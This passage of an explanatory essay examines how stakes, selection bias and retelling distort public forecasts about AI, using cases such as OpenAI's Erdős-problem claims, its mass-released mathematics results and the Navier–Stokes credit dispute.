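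Tsimerman was worried about AI before he took the job that gave him a new stake in it. A year before the announcement, he and Critch had sorted the ways AI might kill everyone into five categories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). He had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, according to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026). Like Ono, he is on leave from his university, so he still has an academic job to lose if the profession collapses.

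Some ties to AI companies involve no pay. In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, AGMAI, whose nine members advise any AI company on how to release mathematical results. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members take no money and that confidentiality is the only limit on what they can say in public. He expects AI companies to try to spin the group's advice for publicity. Members still have a stake, though a much smaller one than shares. They learn of unreleased results early and have some influence over how those results are released, and they could lose both if they fell out with the companies.

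### The claim that warnings are marketing

Companies that build AI also warn that it could kill everyone or put millions out of work, and many critics regard these warnings as advertising. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which held off regulation by casting doubt on the harm they were doing and calling for more research. He argues that AI companies get the same result by talking about harm that has not happened yet.

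In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and made it seem that only the companies could control what they had built. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the industry's voluntary rules, and she went on to push for a weaker AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement among the companies is unlikely, since they could simply have noticed that talk of extinction worked.

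Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, adds that companies about to sell shares have a motive to warn of danger, because they need to justify enormous valuations to investors and a machine that might end civilisation sounds valuable. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

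The argument that warnings about AI serve the companies selling it is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A company can employ people who are sincerely frightened and publicise their views when that helps the company. This explains warnings of mass unemployment better than warnings of extinction. An employer who hears that AI will do the work of half the staff can expect to save on wages, but a warning that AI might kill people gives customers little reason to buy it.

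Kayser-Bril shows that the companies benefited when politicians changed the subject, but not that they planned it. He also has an interest here, because he works for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making and whose work gets more attention when people care about present harms. His comparison with the nuclear industry also counts against his argument. He points out that the industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that an industry with real experience of public fear found it bad for business. According to Fortune (2026), airlines reached a similar conclusion and keep the word "safety" out of their advertising.

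Most leaders of the largest technology companies, like airlines, have not promoted their products by stressing the dangers. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training large AI models and has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other company. He would have a strong reason to spread fear of AI if fear were good advertising, but in a 2023 New Yorker profile he compared AI to a microwave oven.

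Many of the people who warn of danger from AI have no shares to promote. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent, is a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI who stayed in academia. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, though he calls any such number a wild guess. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with extinction risk, and people whose salaries come from that money need the risk to seem real. The same article cites a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who campaign on AI safety, that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI. Somebody choosing a warning purely for its appeal would therefore have chosen a different one, such as job losses.

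Others warned of danger before they had anything to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as the company grew, and by November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would die. He may have changed his mind, or fear may have helped OpenAI attract money and staff when it was small and become a hindrance once it had customers.

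Warnings also make regulation more likely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British Labour MP had proposed a ban on some kinds of AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bode answers that the companies want rules that burden smaller and foreign competitors. Their conduct gives this view some support, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on the largest developers.

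### What would separate marketing from sincere alarm

Evidence helps only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. A company that warns of disaster but keeps building gives only weak evidence of insincerity, because its executives might believe the warning and still think that stopping alone would just let a rival take the lead. Their support for binding rules on every company is a better test, since such rules would remove that reason to continue. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This is some evidence of sincerity, but the employees would give up much less by supporting tools for a slowdown than by accepting one.

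Personal sacrifice is stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was willing to lose his equity. But resigning is a smaller sacrifice than it looks if the employee keeps shares already earned or moves to a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

Specific disclosures would help too. Fortune (2026) reports that the journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg criticised Coxon for offering none. An advertiser would rather warn about AI in general than reveal a particular failure in the company's own product. But confidentiality agreements can also stop a sincere person from giving details, so Coxon's vagueness proves little.

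The most informative evidence would be private, such as whether executives use the same probabilities in board papers and their own financial planning as in interviews. If they did, marketing would be a poor explanation for their warnings. It would be more plausible if the warnings became louder before each funding round and softer whenever a legislature considered a binding bill. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, weeks before the company's planned share sale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this for either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that company staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so the timing alone doesn't show which it was.

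On the evidence so far, companies benefit from some warnings and probably choose which ones to amplify. But marketing is a poor explanation for why so many individuals believe AI is dangerous.

### Why opposing stakes need not cancel out

It is tempting to listen to both sides and settle in the middle. Suppose that someone with all the evidence and no stake would put the chance of some event at 40%, while insiders say 70% and sceptics say 30%. The midpoint is 50%, which is ten points too high. If insiders overstate by a and sceptics understate by c, the midpoint is off by

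(a − c)/2,

and it is right only when a equals c. The mix of speakers matters as well. If a share w of the people one hears are insiders, the average is off by wa − (1 − w)c. In the example, three sceptics for every insider would happen to give the right answer, because 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. But a listener could choose that mix only by knowing both biases, and could then simply correct each forecast.

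Comparing how much money people have at stake doesn't show who is more biased either. An engineer's shares may be worth many times a doctoral student's future salary, but the student may have no other career in mind and may find it harder to think calmly about the question.

Sometimes the two sides lean in the same direction. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu, the Caltech doctoral student who was first to sign the open letter, had urged colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies and written that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community". A campaigner who wants mathematicians to resist and a founder who wants investors' money both gain if people believe that the profession is in danger. If both exaggerate the danger, averaging their forecasts gives too gloomy a result, however many people are asked from each side.

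A listener can learn more from a critic's concession than from the midpoint between opposing claims. In the Coda Story article, Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the companies' talk of having solved mathematics a "PR pitch", but he also said that the models can now "produce real math" and that "you can't say it's all BS".

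## How selection decides which forecasts the public hears

Even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased, the public could still badly misjudge what informed people expect, because some forecasts reach more people than others. This is selection bias, which occurs when the forecasts people see are not a fair sample of the forecasts people hold.

Suppose 1,000 people each give their best guess for the year AI will reach some milestone. The guesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8 years, so about two-thirds fall between 2037 and 2053. Newspapers and social media users widely quote only the 50 people with the earliest guesses. The earliest 5% of a normal distribution lie more than 1.645 standard deviations before the centre, which is about 13 years here, so all 50 name a date before 2032.

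To find their average, take the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, which is 0.103, and divide it by the share of people beyond the cut-off, 0.05. The answer, 2.06, is the distance from the centre to the group's average, in standard deviations. Multiplied by 8 years, it comes to 16.5 years, so the quoted guesses average about 2028.5. (The curve puts a dozen of the guesses before 2027, which nobody would now make, so the exact figures are only illustrative.)

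The 50 also seem to agree with one another. Their guesses have a standard deviation of about 3 years, compared with 8 for the whole group, so a careful reader who checks five sources may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Reading more people of the same sort hardly helps, since the earliest 100 guesses still average 2031.

Selection shifts the quoted average this much only when forecasts vary widely. If their standard deviation were 2 years, the quoted average would be only 4 years too early. People do disagree a lot about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

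A forecast passes through several filters before it reaches the public, and even weak filters can have a strong combined effect. Suppose half of all forecasters expect a milestone early and half expect it late. The early forecasters are 1.5 times as likely to get through each of six stages: working on AI, being free to speak, posting, spreading on a platform, appearing in the news and being remembered. At the end they outnumber the late forecasters by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. If one stage favours the late forecasters by the same factor instead, the early ones still make up 84% of those who remain.

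### Who works on AI

People who already expect great things of AI are more likely to work on it, so AI experts may lean towards forecasting early dates even before any employer pays them.

In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the research group AI Impacts guessed that taking forecasts from groups selected for optimism makes the median predicted date for human-level AI about two decades earlier. It also looked at other suspected biases, including the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict great technologies will arrive shortly before their own likely death. It thought this one probably had little effect.

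Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. In 2012 they concluded that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. If so, expertise added very little. But AI Impacts warned that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison with non-experts. It also pointed out that laypeople may get their dates from experts, which would make the two groups' predictions match even if the experts knew a lot.

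Later surveys start from a list of people instead of a collection of published statements. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Many people ignore such surveys, but nobody was included in this one for making a striking prediction. In autumn 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The make-up of the group still affected the result, since those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the rest.

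By contrast, Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) within one to four years. The gap of nearly two decades is about what AI Impacts would have predicted, but selection may not explain all of it. Doing most economically valuable work is easier than doing every task, the researchers answered more than two years earlier, and company leaders know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen.

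A fairer sample is also not necessarily more accurate. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's models solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years later.

### Who is free to speak

Confidentiality agreements stop employees from discussing unreleased models, including the disappointing ones. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets.

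In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign this agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

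That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements where they prevent criticism about risks. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it was dropping them. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of the largest developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or inside the company, but it does not give them the right to tell a newspaper about a secret model's performance.

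Outsiders can't count the forecasts that these agreements suppressed, because people who keep quiet leave no record. It also isn't clear which way the agreements biased what the public heard, since ex-employees who signed would have had to keep quiet whether they thought the technology was overrated or about to become dangerous. Kokotajlo expects very fast progress, so if he had signed, the public might have lost one of its best-known early forecasts.

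### Who posts and what spreads

Most people who are free to speak rarely do. The Pew Research Center found in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of that group's tweets. The study did not cover their views on AI, but a researcher who thinks "some time around the middle of the century, I'm really not sure" has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts guessed that reasons of this kind make recorded public predictions of human-level AI earlier by less than a decade. It expected a larger effect from people's choice of career.

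Readers then decide what to click and share. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments in which Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that Twitter users were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones, perhaps partly because the false stories tended to be more novel. Both studies concern news in general, so they give only indirect evidence about forecasts. Still, they suggest that a headline like "AI will end mathematics" would probably do better than one predicting a modest change in how mathematicians work.

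People who like dramatic forecasts can spread a confident prediction that the whole AI industry is about to collapse just as readily as an early date. Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 people, the public hears only the earliest 5% and the latest 5%. The average of those forecasts is exactly right, at 2045, but the public sees one camp around 2028 and another around 2061, and may never learn that most people are somewhere in between.

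### Whom journalists quote

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in about 12% of the articles.

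A count of sources shows who prompted the story, but not whether the people from industry gave earlier dates than the professors did. When a company launches a product, the reporter needs somebody to explain it, and the company has somebody ready. The figures are also for British news in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Since then, political, business and education reporters have started covering AI, and they know different people to call.

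Journalists also choose which numbers to report, and a single survey can supply several very different ones. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when the same would be true of every *occupation*. The combined forecast for tasks was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while for occupations it was a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions seem to describe almost the same event, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the 50% dates are 69 years apart.

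A reporter could write that AI researchers see a real chance of machines outdoing people at everything by 2027, or that they don't expect AI to be able to take every job until the next century, and either would be a fair account of one of the survey's answers. The form of the question also made a large difference. Researchers asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do the tasks put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

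### Which forecasts people remember

When a milestone arrives, people look for whoever predicted it, and a large enough group will always contain someone who did. In the example, about 17 of the 1,000 people will have guessed the date to within a year if the milestone arrives at the start of 2030, and a different 17 will have if it arrives at the start of 2060. Whichever group is right will be invited to explain how they knew, although the spread of guesses alone guarantees that some will be close.

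There is good evidence that a spectacular correct forecast is a poor guide to a forecaster's skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, examined economists' predictions in a regular Wall Street Journal survey. The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. People who often predict something extreme will sometimes be right, even if their overall record is poor.

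Forecasters also misremember their own views. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. An insider who says she always expected AI to prove great theorems may be sincere, but a written prediction from the time, such as an old email, would be better evidence.

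Sceptics are selective too. They often cite Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was wrong, but famous misses are as poor a guide to forecasters in general as famous hits. Judging forecasters requires a complete list of their forecasts, recorded before the outcomes were known.

### When companies announce only their successes

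Companies choose which results to publish, and forecasters then build on those results. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. It put the total computing cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 but did not report how many problems the model had tried. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) immediately noticed this omission, although he took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result.

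Ten successes are the expected result of 20 attempts at a 50% success rate, 500 attempts at 2%, or 10,000 attempts at 0.1%. A mathematician wondering whether the model could solve the problem she is working on would want to know the success rate, and the announcement gave her no way to work it out.

*OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, repeated a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried "something like 500 problems". The blogger could not vouch for the source but thought the number was in the expected range. If the model had solved only the ten problems, its success rate would be 2%. A commenter replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unreleased results, which would make the true rate higher. Outsiders could not see the failures or some of the successes, so they could not tell whether 2% was too high or too low.

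Unpublished failures mislead readers less in mathematics than in medicine. If a company runs twenty trials of a useless drug and uses the usual statistical threshold, about one will look like a success by chance, so knowing about the nineteen unpublished trials would change how readers interpret the published one. A correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, so ten proofs were enough to establish that AI could settle hard open problems. But readers could not work out how often the model succeeds, and a forecast about the future of mathematics depends heavily on that.

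OpenAI announced that many mathematical results existed but gave no details. The mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI received more than 600 replies from mathematicians to a survey about the announcement. In late September, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommended that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

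A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and this time it said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's recommendations. But AGMAI had asked for the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, and OpenAI supplied them for only ten results. OpenAI also declined AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use.

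Knowing that 4,000 problems were tried lets readers calculate a success rate, which is 9.3% for the 372 successes. But "solutions or progress" includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs almost immediately, which barely changes the rate.

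Counting only the successes also makes each result look cheaper. OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. But the model tried almost eleven problems for each one on which it made progress. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result really cost roughly $1,100 to $10,800. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but a university that budgeted from the successes alone would underestimate the cost by a factor of about eleven.

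Even a rate depends on choices that readers may not see. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference does not necessarily mean the model became worse, because a company can change such a rate substantially by picking easier or harder problems, or by allowing more attempts at each. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so more attempts would probably have solved more of the problems. But one of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had managed to before, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

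Famous problems do not seem to have been less likely to be solved. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rate as most important. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them was 18%, about twice the rate for the whole set. The model may be no worse at famous problems than at obscure ones, or OpenAI may have worked harder on the problems that would attract attention. Someone who knew only the overall rate would have underestimated the rate for the problems that make headlines.

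People can now cite whichever part of the release suits them. A founder raising money can cite the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported results, and a professor defending a department's budget can cite the 3,628 on which it reported nothing. Neither number shows how quickly the rate is changing. To show that, OpenAI would have to give its next model the same 4,000 problems, with the same effort on each, and publish the count whatever the result.

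## How claims about AI lose their source as they spread

Most readers see a claim about AI only after several people have repeated it, and each of them may have changed it slightly. Over about a week in October 2025, a joke about a literature search turned into an announcement that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had solved ten famous open problems.

### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left a huge number of unsolved problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track which ones people had solved. He built it for his own use and half expected that nobody else would visit, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

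Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made the first post. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he called GPT-5 superhuman at literature search and joked that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". A few days later Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, raised the count to ten problems "listed as open", with partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, passed this on as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all had been open for decades.

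Where Sellke had written "listed as open", Weil wrote "previously unsolved". Weil's "found solutions" was literally true, since a solution can be found in a library, but hardly anyone would read it that way next to "unsolved".

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on the site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

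Hassabis runs a competitor, so his scorn alone would have been weak evidence. Bloom's correction was much stronger evidence, because he knows what the labels on his own site mean and correcting the claim meant admitting gaps in his own reading. He also said the model's ability to search the literature was "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration.

In November, Weil, Bubeck, Sellke and eleven others published a more careful version, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). It reports "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems". The eleven cases of partial progress had become ten, all from existing papers, plus a corrected misprint. The paper also describes a new result, in which an idea from GPT-5 and suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site together settled problem 848.

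People without shares in an AI company make the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Bloom's site that a language model had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone to search the literature harder. The following month, a team led by Google DeepMind avoided the confusion by reporting the four problems its AI had solved separately from the nine for which it had found forgotten solutions.

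### What some critics got wrong

Some critics of OpenAI exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had named the papers, and Bubeck and colleagues found its references generally accurate. Some of the papers were hard to recognise as answers. The one that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. GPT-5 found only partial progress on problem 750, in a paper about a slightly different question, and supplied the easy missing step. OpenAI employees wrote this account, but anyone can look up the papers.

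Bloom's correction removed a reason to think that GPT-5 could solve open problems, but it wasn't evidence that AI couldn't, because the model had mostly been searching for existing proofs. A reader who concluded from the episode that AI could not do research mathematics would have made a larger mistake. The sensible response was to return to what one had believed before Weil's post and to trust his next announcement less.

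Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's favourite conjectures. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, roughly as n to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

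This time Bloom vouched for the result. He is one of nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter proof checked by people, and he calls the original AI proof "completely valid". Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, writes that he would have recommended it to the Annals of Mathematics, a top journal in the field, "without any hesitation". OpenAI had approached the mathematicians, so they were not a random sample of experts, but other specialists can check the published argument without trusting them. Bubeck himself was modest about the result, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

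### What drops out in the retelling

News coverage of an AI claim can easily leave out a researcher's company affiliation. *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems”*, an article on the gaming site Mein-MMO, introduced Sellke as an assistant professor at Harvard. That was true, but the November paper also lists him under OpenAI. Readers could easily have thought that an independent academic had backed the company's claim.

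Sometimes a claim gets attributed to a different speaker. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of AI companies, blames Bubeck for the claim in his newsletter post *Erdosgate* and never mentions Weil. Bubeck did repeat it, to about 100,000 viewers by Marcus's count, but most of the trouble came from Weil's wording.

Even a quotation can change. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Bloom had called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", when he had written "misrepresentation". The change shifts the blame from whoever made the statement to whoever misunderstood it.

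Claims also lose their qualifications as they spread. OpenAI described the unit distance result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem "central to a subfield of mathematics". *OpenAI reasoning model disproves 80-year-old Erdős geometry conjecture* (Çıtak, 2026) repeats the claim as fact, but refers only to a "significant open problem" and drops the condition that it be central to a subfield. By that looser standard, someone could argue that an earlier result came first.

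A true statement about AI can become false when it is repeated without its date. In the November 2025 paper, Gowers wrote that "we have not yet reached the stage" where a language model is likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. That was a fair judgment by a mathematician who had been using the models. Anyone who quoted it without its date after May 2026 would have been wrong, and would have attributed to Gowers a view he had since revised.

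Claims can lose their uncertainty as easily as their source. If someone drops the "might" from Ken Ono's warning that the mathematics profession "might not even exist", the warning becomes a forecast he never made.

The words "found", "proved" and "checked" need the most care. "Found" can mean located in a library or discovered for the first time. "Proved" is clear only if the reader knows exactly which statement was proved. Gowers first heard about the unit distance result from Bubeck on a video call and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it. This was "a big relief", because he could more easily imagine a machine stumbling on a counterexample than having the deep new idea a proof would have needed. The claim had changed in a single conversation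 between two experts, though neither was trying to mislead anyone.

Saying a proof was "checked" means little unless readers know who or what checked it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote it up. A computer check in Lean is far stronger, though people must still confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

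A claim can also lose its source before anyone repeats it. The researchers Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, and after several wrong attempts it gave them an elegant proof. They could easily have announced the proof as new in good faith, but they later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published exactly the same argument almost three years earlier. When they asked again in a fresh session, GPT-5 found Alon's paper.

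### The credit dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem because of a claim that had lost its source. In late August and early September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were writing up a proof that, under the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid, a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite. By the time rumours of their work reached OpenAI on 1 September, the story was that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster heard a version from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else.

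OpenAI then set its newest internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Sam Altman wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The company said the work cost millions of dollars. The rumour that prompted it was false, but it led to a proven theorem within a week.

Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster published a statement about how OpenAI had treated him and Alpöge. OpenAI announced its proof about twelve hours later. Everyone who gave an account had something at stake. OpenAI wanted to show what its model could do, Alpöge works for its main competitor, and Buckmaster had spent most of a year on a problem where OpenAI overtook him in days.

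The formal proof settles the mathematics. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check the Lean version by computer, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for it. But a Lean file doesn't record who had which idea, how much people helped or what the model had learned from.

OpenAI's admissions settle several other points, because it had no reason to invent them. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says it started after hearing the rumours and acknowledges that the pair were first to the Euler result with an outside force. It also says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The pair had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into it.

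Both sides also built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who devised the general approach. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

Other points rest on memories of private calls. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he "never ever" asked for this on Alpöge's own work, and that the discussion was about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author. He admits saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since Buckmaster also describes a proposal that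 he alone write up OpenAI's result. Axios reported that Bubeck had allegedly "pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship" but did not say which paper, which makes the charge sound worse.

They also agree that Bubeck made a remark about Buckmaster's career after Buckmaster had talked of going public. Buckmaster took it as a threat. Bubeck apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he took the words back at once. A reader can usually rely on facts that two opponents agree on, but no document shows what Bubeck meant.

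Bubeck had told Alpöge in a text message, which he confirms is genuine, that the model needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own account describes a good deal of steering. Its staff assigned variants of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems, gave them the model's solution to a version of the Euler problem, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. But according to Bubeck, nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both may be right, if Bubeck meant only mathematical ideas and Buckmaster was counting the management too.

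OpenAI says the two sides' proofs "differ significantly", while Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Specialists can settle this by comparing the published papers. A close resemblance would not show that OpenAI copied anything, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

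Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the pair's drafts played any part in training. The Next Web lists information that would help answer this, including which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. Until such records appear, any claim that OpenAI did or didn't use their work goes beyond the public evidence.

Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data, and that he was accusing nobody. But four days after the announcement, Eastman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Claims Breakthrough in Navier-Stokes Equation*, on a conservative legal blog, that Buckmaster "asserts OpenAI cribbed the work". A day later, Watts Up With That? (2026), a site about climate change, carried the same headline and summary. A search would turn up both articles, but the second adds no evidence to the first.

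Simplification can also favour OpenAI. One Scientific American article said the pair worked with Anthropic's language models but did not mention OpenAI's, so a reader would not have guessed why Buckmaster was worried about his drafts.

### When the original leaves out an affiliation

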